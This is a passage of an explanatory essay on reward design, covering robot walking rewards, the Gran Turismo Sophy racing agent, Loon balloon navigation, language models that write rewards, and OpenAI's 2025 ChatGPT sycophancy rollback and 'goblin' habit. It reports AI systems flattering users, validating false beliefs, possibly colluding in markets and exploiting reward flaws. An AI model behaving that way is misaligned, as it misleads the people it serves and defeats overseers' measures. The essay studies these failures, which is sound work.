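The simulations used Q-learning, a fairly simple learning method, in a market where the same agents meet repeatedly. Real trading firms change their systems and face new competitors, so the simulations don't show that these firms' agents are colluding. The result also applies less directly to JPMorgan's engine and Aiden, which carry out clients' orders rather than speculate on private information.

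If such behaviour did arise, price collars and position limits would be unlikely to catch it, because the agents profit by trading less and so stay well within them. RTS 6 requires each firm to monitor its own trading and its clients' for manipulation, but a firm can't see how its competitors' agents respond. Detecting the pattern would probably take a regulator with trading records from several firms and an estimate of what profits would be under competition.

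## Walking robots, racing cars and balloons

Robots, like trading systems, usually train in a simulator first, because an untrained policy could wreck a real machine. But a simulated robot can earn a high score with movements that would burn out a real motor. Engineers therefore reward how the robot moves as well as where it goes, and they have to guess which simulated movements will cause problems on a real robot.

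### Nine terms for a walking robot

ANYmal is a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, with 12 motorised joints. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it to follow commands for speed and direction over slopes, stairs and rough ground. Fifty times a second, the policy picks a target position for each joint. The reward has nine terms:

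| Term | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the commanded speed | 1 | Going where the operator wants |
| Match to the commanded turning rate | 0.5 | Turning as told |
| Vertical speed, squared | −4 | Prevents bouncing |
| Rolling and pitching speed, squared | −0.05 | Prevents wobbling |
| Joint speeds and accelerations, squared | −0.001 | Prevents jerky joints |
| Motor torques, squared | −0.00002 | Prevents straining the motors |
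| Changes in the joint targets, squared | −0.25 | Prevents abrupt commands |
| Number of collisions | −0.001 | Keeps knees and shins off obstacles |
| Each foot's time in the air, minus half a second | 2 | Prevents short, shuffling steps |

The program multiplies each weight by the length of a time step, so the weights are in points per second. The first two terms use the formula

match = exp(−error² ÷ 0.25).

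A robot commanded to move at 1 metre per second earns 0.78 points a second for speed if it moves at 0.75 metres per second, 0.37 if it moves at 0.5, and 0.02 if it stands still. When the command is to walk straight ahead, the motionless robot also earns the full 0.5 points a second for not turning.

The size of a weight is a poor guide to a term's influence, because the terms have different units. The torque weight is tiny, but if all 12 motors exert 20 newton-metres, the squares add up to 4,800 and the penalty is about 0.1 points a second. Doubling the torque quadruples the penalty to 0.38. The penalty for resting a knee against a step for a whole second is only 0.001. A stronger deterrent to collisions is the rule that any contact with the robot's body counts as a crash and ends the run, so the robot loses any reward it would have earned afterwards.

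Even with nine reward terms, the trained robots often dragged a leg or held their bodies too high or too low. No term measures body height, and the air-time term addresses dragging only indirectly. Rudin and colleagues removed these faults by adjusting the weights, but they don't say which weights they changed.

They also tested the reward on other robots. It worked unchanged on an older ANYmal and on one carrying an arm that added about 20% to its weight. For the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much, they reduced the torque penalty. Cassie, a two-legged robot, learned to walk only after they added a reward for standing on one foot.

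The main advance was faster training. The team simulated thousands of robots at once on a single graphics processor and trained a policy for rough ground in under 20 minutes, compared with 120 hours for an earlier method. At that speed, an engineer could try about 24 versions of the reward in an eight-hour day.

Companies that sell legged robots publish less about their rewards. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, said in 2025 that it rewards its walking policy for staying close to examples of human walking, with other terms for commanded speed, power use and resistance to pushes. Copying a human gait may make some of the hand-written terms in the table unnecessary, because people already walk smoothly. Figure didn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't see how it balances a natural gait against power use or speed.

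### Penalties that grow during training

A robot can avoid most penalties for effort by never moving. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* that an earlier ANYmal moved unnaturally when penalties on torque and joint speed were low, and stood still when they were high.

Their solution was to start with small penalties and increase them. They multiplied every term except the main objective by a factor k, which started at 0.3 and rose after each round of training according to

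new k = (old k)^0.997.

This gives 0.41 after 100 rounds, 0.61 after 300 and 0.94 after 1,000. The effect is easiest to see with invented scores:

| Behaviour | Reward for speed | Full penalties | Score at k = 0.3 | Score at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Clumsy walk | 10 | 12 | 6.4 | −2 |
| Smooth walk | 10 | 4 | 8.8 | 6 |

If the penalties are at full strength from the start, a robot that can only walk clumsily gets more reward by standing still, and it may never learn to walk smoothly. Starting with small penalties makes even clumsy walking worth more reward than standing still, and the robot can improve its gait as the penalties rise. This kind of shaping lacks the guarantee that potential-based shaping has, but it fades as k approaches 1, so the policy finishes training on almost exactly the reward the engineers wanted.

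A robot can also avoid penalties by falling over, because that ends the run. Suppose it loses 10 points a second for each metre per second of error in its speed. Early in training, a robot that is off by 1 metre per second for a whole six-second run loses 60 points, while one that falls over immediately loses only one. Several of the driving rewards in the earlier audit had a similar fault.

Hwangbo and colleagues avoided this by limiting how much a large error could matter. In their walking task, the reward per second for matching the commanded speed is

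10 ÷ (e^(4d) + 2 + e^(−4d)),

where d is the error in metres per second. It is 2.5 for a perfect match, about 1.05 for an error of 0.5 and 0.18 for an error of 1. A beginner earns very little but doesn't build up a huge loss, so it has less reason to fall. The engineers never tuned the one-point cost of falling. Since only the ratios between weights matter, they fixed it and adjusted everything else around it.

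They also tuned the discount factor for each task by watching the results. Halving the value of a reward every 2 seconds worked almost as well as halving it every 5.8 seconds, but the robot stood less naturally. A shorter halving time gives less weight to the small, steady penalty for holding an awkward pose.

Tuning the walking rewards took about two days. A policy for getting up after a fall took about a week, partly because the engineer who trained it had never worked with a real robot. The main difficulty was writing penalties for dangers such as hard impacts, fast-swinging legs and blows to fragile parts. Getting the robot to stand up at all was as easy as the other tasks, but the engineers revised the penalties several times to make it stand up safely.

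### When a good reward fails on the real robot

Hwangbo and colleagues also showed how much depends on the simulator by training three walking policies that differed only in the model of the motors used in training. The first model assumed that motors respond instantly and perfectly. The second combined the motors' actual control code with measured and hand-tuned values for delays and friction, and took the engineers more than a week to tune. The third was a small neural network that had learned from the real motors how commands turn into torque.

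On the real robot, the first two policies shook violently and fell before completing a step. The third walked for five minutes without failing. Changing the reward weights would not have revealed the problem in advance, because each policy was trained to do well in its own simulator. The data for the successful motor model took less than four minutes to collect.

With that model, the robot reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% above its previous record and close to its simulated speed of 1.58. The engineers also trained on 30 versions of the simulated robot with different masses and joint positions. A policy that earns a high average reward across all 30 can't depend on the exact measurements of any one version.

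Rudin's team similarly varied the friction of the ground, added noise to the sensor readings and shoved the simulated robots every ten seconds. Their real robot still coped less well than the simulated ones, mainly because its map of the ground was inaccurate. This mattered most at high speed, so they limited the commanded speed to 0.6 metres per second. The limit was simpler than adding a reward term for caution and didn't require retraining.

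Some limits also prove too strict. The policy for getting up worked on its first attempt on the real robot, but it succeeded every time only after the engineers relaxed the limits on joint speed. The final test covered nine starting positions, including one with the robot almost upside down.

### A racing reward with eight terms

Gran Turismo Sophy is a racing agent that Sony built for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. In this case the simulator is the place where the policy will be used, so the physics can't be wrong. What the engineers couldn't simulate accurately was the other drivers. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe a reward with up to eight terms, whose weights they tuned by hand for each track:

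| Term | Calculation before weighting |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or zero while off the course |
| Off course | −(seconds off the course × speed²) |
| Wall contact | −(seconds touching a wall × speed²) |
| Tyre slip | Penalty for tyres sliding away from the direction they point |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby rival, negative when the agent loses ground |
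| Any collision | −1 for each step in which the agent touches another car |
| Rear-end collision | −(difference in velocity)² when the agent hits a car ahead |
| Unsporting collision | A further −1 for contact that is probably the agent's fault |

The progress term gives the agent feedback ten times a second, long before it can finish a lap. By itself, it would reward cutting corners, so the engineers stopped counting progress made off the course and added a penalty. When they removed the penalty in a test on one track, the share of laps that stayed within the boundaries fell from 98% to 90%, and laps became about half a second slower.

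Squaring the speed produced penalties so large that they made training unstable on Sarthe, the track that hosts the 24 Hours of Le Mans, where cars exceed 300 km/h. Before weighting, the penalty for half a second off the course is 5,000 points at 100 km/h, but 45,000 at 300 km/h. The engineers used plain speed instead, which reduces these penalties to 50 and 150 points, and doubled the penalty at two difficult sets of bends.

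Rewarding progress alone also didn't teach the agent to race. It learned to follow a fast rival, because following earned plenty of reward without risking a crash. The passing term made overtaking worthwhile. It also subtracts reward when a rival gains ground, so the agent can't gain reward by repeatedly letting a car past and overtaking it again.

### Aggression and sportsmanship

Human stewards judge collisions in competitive racing. They tolerate some contact and consider context, such as how badly a bump affected the other car. The game gave Sophy data on when two cars touched but not on who was at fault.

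Wurman and colleagues first tried to assign blame for each collision based on its circumstances and penalise the agent accordingly. As these rules became more detailed, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. For the final races, the team penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and added penalties for contact that was likely to be unacceptable. This is unfair by racing standards, but it gives the agent a reason to leave room for other drivers' mistakes.

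On Sarthe, by contrast, raising the penalty for any collision made the agent very timid, so the team added the term for unsporting collisions instead. It applies when the agent hits a rival from behind or from the side on a straight, or when cars touch in a bend for any reason other than a rival hitting the agent from behind. The agent could then stay competitive in close racing while receiving larger penalties for the contact stewards were most likely to object to.

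The choice of opponents also affected aggression, so two teams could use the same collision weights and get agents that drive very differently. Agents that trained only against the game's slower built-in drivers became too aggressive, and agents that trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive. Racing only against copies of itself left Sophy unprepared for people, who might brake a fraction of a second earlier than it would. The final agent trained against a mixture of earlier versions of itself and built-in drivers.

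Four Sophy cars raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo players in July 2021 and lost 86 points to 70. In a rematch that October, they won 104 to 52. Between the races, the engineers enlarged the network, improved the training and the opponents, and made small changes to the rewards. Because they made these changes together, the result doesn't show how much the new rewards helped. Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

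The team chose the final policy through tests and human judgement, not by reward alone. Training produced thousands of slightly different policies, and one might be better at overtaking but worse in a difficult bend. The engineers filtered them by lap times and collisions, then tested the rest in set situations. A committee studied the scores and videos, ran a tournament between the best candidates and had the finalists race against test drivers, whose opinions counted in the decision. For the crowded start at Sarthe, the team tried many versions of the reward and eventually used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres.

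One referee complained that the result depended on "plenty of human guidance", including the design of the reward, according to Nature's *Peer Review File*. The team replied that human judgement was necessary because nobody had a precise definition of sportsmanship. This seems right, and their experience with assigning blame for collisions supports it. The collision terms were proxies, so people had to watch the races to find out whether a change had improved the driving.

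Another referee, the engineer J. Christian Gerdes, suggested that the passing reward covered too short a period for the agent to learn when overtaking was unwise. The discount factor supports his explanation. At 0.9896 per step and ten steps a second, a reward 6.6 seconds away counts for half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 22 seconds away counts for a tenth, while a lap of Sarthe takes more than three minutes. Wurman and colleagues acknowledge that Sophy often overtakes at the first opportunity, leaving its rival enough straight track to pass it again. It also tries to pass cars that are about to slow down for a penalty, where a human might wait.

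Sony released versions of Sophy to players of Gran Turismo 7 in 2023. Ordinary players want an enjoyable race more than an unbeatable opponent, so the reward used to train the agent that beat champions may not be the best one for them.

### Keeping a balloon within 50 kilometres

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, supplied internet access from balloons in the stratosphere until it closed in 2021. A Loon balloon couldn't steer sideways. It could only rise or sink in search of a wind blowing the right way, and it had to stay near the people it served. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to do this with a reward based mainly on the distance d from a ground station:

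reward = 1 if d is at most 50 km

reward = 0.4 × 2^(−(d − 50) ÷ 100) if d is more than 50 km.

The reward drops from 1 to 0.4 as the balloon crosses the boundary and then halves every 100 km, reaching 0.2 at 150 km and 0.1 at 250 km. If the reward were zero everywhere outside the circle, a balloon that had drifted far away would get no immediate credit for coming closer. The drop at the boundary still makes being just outside much worse than being inside.

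Power matters because the balloon runs on batteries at night, and these also power its communications equipment. The balloon pumps in air to sink, which takes energy, and releases air to rise. The Balloon Learning Environment, a public simulator based on this work, treats the energy needed to release air as negligible. The reward therefore penalises only descents made without surplus solar power, multiplying the distance reward by between 0.65 and 0.95 depending on how hard the pump is working.

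Multiplying the distance reward by an energy factor, instead of subtracting a fixed penalty, makes the energy penalty smaller when the balloon is far away and most needs to move. The descent that uses the most energy lowers the reward by 0.35 inside the circle, but by only 0.07 at 150 km, where the distance reward is 0.2. Even that descent leaves a reward of 0.65 inside the circle, which is better than the 0.4 just outside it.

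Inside the circle, the reward doesn't depend on the balloon's distance from the station. This suits an internet service that works equally well anywhere within range, and it probably explains why the learned policy flew differently from Loon's older controller, StationSeeker. StationSeeker headed quickly for the station, often overshot it and had to turn back. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) reports that the learned policy moved more slowly, prioritized staying inside the circle and used far less power.

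A flat reward can also encourage risky flying. In later simulations by other researchers, some balloons learned to travel along the boundary, where a small change in the wind could carry them out. A reward that kept rising towards the centre increased the average time they spent inside. The same change might have made Loon's balloons use more power to approach a point they didn't need to reach.

In simulation, StationSeeker kept balloons within 50 km of their target an average of 40.5% of the time and the learned policy kept them there 55.1% of the time, a gain of about 3.5 hours a day, according to figures AI Business quotes from the scientific paper. The first real-world comparison took place over Peru in July 2019, with one balloon under each controller. The balloon under the learned policy stayed closer to its target throughout, but this was weak evidence because two balloons can meet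 different winds.

The second test was much more convincing. Over 39 days, the learned policy flew a group of balloons above the Pacific for nearly 3,000 hours. Candido, who was Loon's chief technology officer, says the engineers chose a place where StationSeeker was known to do very well. The learned policy still kept its balloons in range more often, and used less power. Loon then adopted it for normal operations. As with the cooling plants, the engineers relied on a separate safety layer around the network, rather than on the reward, to prevent dangerous commands.

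Reinforcement learning may not be the best way to maximise this kind of reward. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a planner that repeatedly computes a flight path using a model of the winds and the balloon. In simulation, it increased time within the radius by 24% over a leading learned policy. The planner does more computing during the flight, whereas most of the computing for Loon's policy took place before launch.

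### Language models that write rewards

Ma, Liang and colleagues tried to automate the trial and error with Eureka, a program they introduced in 2023. It uses a language model, originally GPT-4, to write the reward as computer code:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes 16 different reward functions.
2. The program trains a policy on each one.
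3. It compares the policies using a separate measure of success that people have supplied, such as how far the robot ran, and keeps the best reward.
4. The language model receives that reward's results, including how the value of each term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. The process usually runs for five rounds.

The statistics for each term help the language model find faults in the reward. If a term hardly changes during training, for instance, the policy may be unable to affect it, or its weight may be too small. The language model can then rescale the term, rewrite it or drop it. Engineers do much the same when they tune a reward by hand.

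Eureka's rewards trained better policies than human-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. The human rewards were a strong baseline because they were the ones supplied with the benchmark tasks, written by experts. But a full Eureka run tries 80 rewards, and a person with the time and computing power to test 80 versions might also have improved on the originals. At 20 minutes each, 80 training runs take about 27 hours one after another, so the method depends on fast simulators like the one Rudin's team used.

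Eureka also still relies on people to define success. If they measure only how far a robot runs, the score won't steer the language model toward rewards that protect the robot's motors.

Some of Eureka's creators dealt with this in 2024 with DrEureka, a version of the method adapted for real robots. They added safety instructions to the language model's prompt, asking for rewards that also favoured smooth movement and a steady body. Engineers had already built some of these concerns into ANYmal's reward by hand. Without such instructions, the language model tended to write rewards for speed that led to movements unsuitable for a real robot.

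DrEureka also uses the language model to decide how much to vary the simulator. It first tests a trained policy under different values of friction, gravity and other physical properties to find where the policy stops working. The language model then uses those results to choose the ranges for further training. On a real four-legged robot, the resulting policies walked 34% faster and 20% farther than policies trained with an existing human-designed reward and ranges. Because DrEureka changed both the reward and the simulator settings, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reward.

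## Two reward errors OpenAI traced in ChatGPT

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, much as Rudin's team trained a walking robot on nine terms. The robot's terms measured physical quantities such as speed and torque, but some of ChatGPT's rewards are judgements about written answers, and it is harder to tell which qualities these encourage. OpenAI traced two of ChatGPT's habits to its rewards and published the findings. One was flattery, which became much worse with an update in April 2025. The other was mentioning goblins, which became more common from late 2025 until OpenAI found the cause in 2026.

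### Adding up the rewards

A chat model begins as a network that predicts text. Engineers first train it to imitate good answers written by people or existing models, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signals are meant to measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

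OpenAI doesn't publish the weights on these signals, but a standard formula shows what happens when they are combined. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, assume that training seeks a high reward without moving too far from the model it started with. The best policy then gives response y to prompt x the probability

π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × e^(βr(x, y)) ÷ Z(x).

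Here π_base is the starting model, r is the total reward, β sets how strongly training favors higher reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one response scores Δ more than another, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e^(βΔ).

Suppose a frank answer and a flattering one start equally likely, the main reward favours the frank one by 0.20 points, and β is 20. The engineers plan to add three improvements, each of which would inadvertently shift the reward 0.07 points towards flattery.

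| Improvements added | Frank answer's lead | Chance of the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.8% |
| Any one | 0.13 | 6.9% |
| Any two | 0.06 | 23% |
| All three | −0.01 | 55% |

When engineers test each improvement separately, flattery rises by about five percentage points each time. They might reasonably expect a rate of about 17% with all three together, but they get 55%. The rewards only add up, but the exponential turns small changes in reward into large changes in behaviour when competing responses have similar rewards.

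### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's update process is roughly to test many small changes to a model independently and then combine them. The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, but a thumbs-up is more ambiguous because people may press it for an answer that is right or for one that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. The updated model praised people too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

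Engineers can weaken a signal without changing its weight by adding another signal. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the other signals' weights add up to 1, the primary signal has half of the total weight. Adding another signal with a weight of 1 reduces its share to a third.

### The tests before release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a new model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

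These tests were badly suited to finding the fault because none of their measures showed whether users had received good advice. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The ratings were also part of the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both the reward and the tests' ratings. Whether users came back each day was a separate measure, but flattery can raise that too.

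The two accounts differ on how clear the human warnings were. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH validated users and prolonged conversations too readily, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if those discussions were left out of the formal test results, which would be a serious gap in the process.

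OpenAI's release checks also had no test for sycophancy, even though its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Without such a test, OpenAI had to weigh a few experts' unease against favourable numbers, and it based its decision on the numbers.

### Five days from release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
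| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published its first explanation |
| Friday 2 May | Published a longer one |

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Engineers can change it much faster than they can retrain a model, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that it affects behaviour less than training does.

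Users began complaining almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Yet people in the A/B test had, on average, liked the same model. Unlike a thumbs-up, a complaint can describe what is wrong with an answer.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to a version from late March, known as GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. An older version would have been less flattering, but OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

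OpenAI first blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The employees who examined HH's ingredients similarly found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But GG was already too flattering before the April update added its new signal, so that signal can't be the whole cause. Earlier models may have learned from user ratings in other ways, since OpenAI describes such ratings as a normal part of training. The most direct test would be to retrain the April model without the new signal and compare the two versions, but neither of OpenAI's posts reports doing this.

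### New rules for releases

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (made-up facts) as grounds for blocking a release, based on rough measurements or expert judgement, even if the A/B results were good. This addresses the April decision, but it doesn't settle how much unease among testers should outweigh a favourable A/B test. People will still have to judge that under pressure to release.

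The company also said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its release checks
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release
- give hands-on testing more weight
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in the training signal. YouTube and Netflix have tried to reward long-term satisfaction too.

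### Sycophancy since the rollback

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI targeted sycophancy directly by scoring responses to realistic conversations for it and using the score as a reward signal in training. Shapira and colleagues propose a more exact version, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a user's false beliefs. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common, and it otherwise changes the trained policy as little as possible.

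On OpenAI's offline test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The live figures are more convincing than the offline score because they come from a random sample of actual answers. However, as at YouTube, the reward and the tests both relied on the company's definition of the problem, which may have missed some kinds of flattery.

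OpenAI also kept user approval as part of the system. It continued to train GPT-5's router, the program that chose which model should answer each message, on users' preferences, when they switched models, and measured correctness.

Outside researchers found improvements too, though they mostly tested how the model responded to people in distress. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. That month OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, a subject the company was researching in May but did not yet include in its release checks.

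Newer models also do badly in long conversations. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a user who is wrong and never gives in. On each turn, it reads the chatbot's last reply and presents a new argument. The researchers started 100 conversations with a question that assumes something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and another 100 with a request for advice based on a stereotype. A chatbot counted as giving way only if it stated the false claim or stereotype as true, without qualification.

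| Model | False claim: within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype: within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false claims include 2 to 8 conversations per model in which the chatbot never gave the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, which might have biased the results in its favour, although it agreed with a human judge on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

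OpenAI's model resisted best of the four, but it still eventually accepted most of the false claims. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day and came to believe its validation. A five-turn test would be a poor measure of their risk, even though few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the right answer in 50–89% of the cases they analysed in which the model gave way, so teaching those models more facts probably wouldn't help much.

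Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found little progress across the industry in a broader comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They sent 60 requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6. Each request mentioned which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for that choice than against it, and this imbalance showed no significant trend after 2024. The same was true when they rated flattery and agreement instead.

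This seems to conflict with the nearly threefold improvement in OpenAI's offline score. But the comparison covered the whole market, so progress at one company might not show in the average. The requests were also about matters such as investing or sharing money, whereas OpenAI tested conversations that resembled its own traffic. OpenAI probably reduced the conspicuous flattery of early 2025, but chatbots still have a more general bias towards the user's view. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes further research in which AI systems approved of users' behaviour more often than people did, even when the behaviour was unsafe or unethical.

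### Whether users want flattery

The success of HH in its A/B test suggests that users reward flattery. But Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people to make decisions with the help of either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic, and people rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable.

The ordinary chatbot was already biased towards users' initial views, so this result doesn't show that people would prefer a chatbot without that bias. The participants were also making a specific decision, for which information is valuable, while people use ChatGPT for many other reasons, including company. A thumbs-up may therefore be a fairly good signal in some kinds of conversation and a poor one in others, which is a reason not to weight it equally in all of them.

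In the experiment, talking to the ordinary chatbot also brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because it gave them useful information despite its bias. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the effect was only 0.03 and not statistically significant. A company that relied on ratings would have had trouble seeing this loss, because the two chatbots' usefulness ratings differed by just 0.07 points.

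OpenAI still has an incentive to favour whatever brings people back. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In response to the April failure, OpenAI had promised a choice of personalities, so that a single default wouldn't have to suit everyone. Training one of those personalities led to the second reward error.

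### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes Nerdy, a personality users could select in ChatGPT's settings. For this personality, OpenAI instructed the model to use playful language and show enthusiasm for science. It used a reward signal for that style to train its models to follow these instructions.

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the release, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still rare enough that nobody was very concerned.

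The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4 in early 2026, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in Nerdy responses. These made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as any other response.

This pointed to Nerdy but not necessarily to its reward, since instructions to be playful could by themselves produce some mentions of goblins. However, mentions had been rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

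### Auditing one reward among many

To find the cause, OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to go through responses from reinforcement learning:

1. They took responses to the same task and separated those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" from those that didn't.
2. They compared the scores that each reward signal gave to the two groups.
3. They repeated this across many datasets and looked for a signal that consistently preferred the creature words.

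With invented scores for one task, the comparison might look like this:

| Reward signal | Average with the word | Average without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.82 | −0.01 |
| Helpfulness | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Nerdy style | 0.78 | 0.66 | +0.12 |

Keeping the task the same matters because answers about fantasy games, for example, mention goblins more often and might score higher or lower for unrelated reasons. In the real audit, the Nerdy reward stood out immediately. It gave higher scores to responses with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

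The theory explains why this difference is the right thing to measure. Shapira and colleagues show that when training pushes gently, the change in how often a behaviour occurs is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward with it − average reward without it),

where p is how often the starting model does it. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, β is 1 and the difference is 0.12, as in the table. The word then becomes about 12% more common. If later training started from the result and pushed in the same direction, nine such rounds would nearly triple its frequency. The formula also shows that training can't amplify something the starting model never does, because p would be zero. An occasional goblin was enough to start with.

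The audit has two weaknesses. The 76.2% counts how often the difference was positive, but OpenAI doesn't say how large the difference was. Responses that mention goblins are also likely to be more playful in other ways, so they may have scored higher because of the general style the reward was designed to encourage. Scoring the same responses again with only "goblin" replaced by a duller word would show whether the word itself raised the score.

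The method also works only for a habit that somebody has already noticed. Flattery is harder to search for than mentions of goblins because it can take any wording, so a person or a model would first have to classify the responses in an audit for sycophancy. Engineers could then check a thumbs-up reward the same way before using it, by comparing its scores for frank and flattering answers to the same question.

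### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But when the researchers tracked the creature words during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions, though from a much lower starting point without them. If mentions of goblins quadrupled in Nerdy answers, for example, they nearly quadrupled in other answers. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so training that changes one can easily affect the other.

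The habit also reached later models through supervised fine-tuning, for which OpenAI uses some of its models' own responses as examples. Once the reward had made mentions of goblins more common, more of them appeared in these examples, and the next model learned to imitate them whatever personality it was using. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

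Fine-tuning data may also matter for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked three families of open models through training. Supervised fine-tuning generally increased sycophancy more than any other stage on a test of whether models echo users' opinions. Results were less consistent on a test of whether models drop a correct answer when challenged. One family's rate of doing so rose from 24.5% to 53.4% during fine-tuning, but in all three families the fine-tuned model did better than the base model. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, removing a faulty reward would not remove the sycophancy they learn from fine-tuning examples.

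OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's reasoning version then mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward signal responsible and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. The reward, the fine-tuning data or both could have caused the increase, and OpenAI doesn't separate their effects.

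This time OpenAI could not go back to a version without the problem unless it gave up the new model. Employees noticed the goblin references while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI again used written instructions as a quick fix, telling the model not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The rule appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*, and became public on the code-sharing site GitHub a few days before OpenAI explained it.

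## How coding and reasoning models are rewarded

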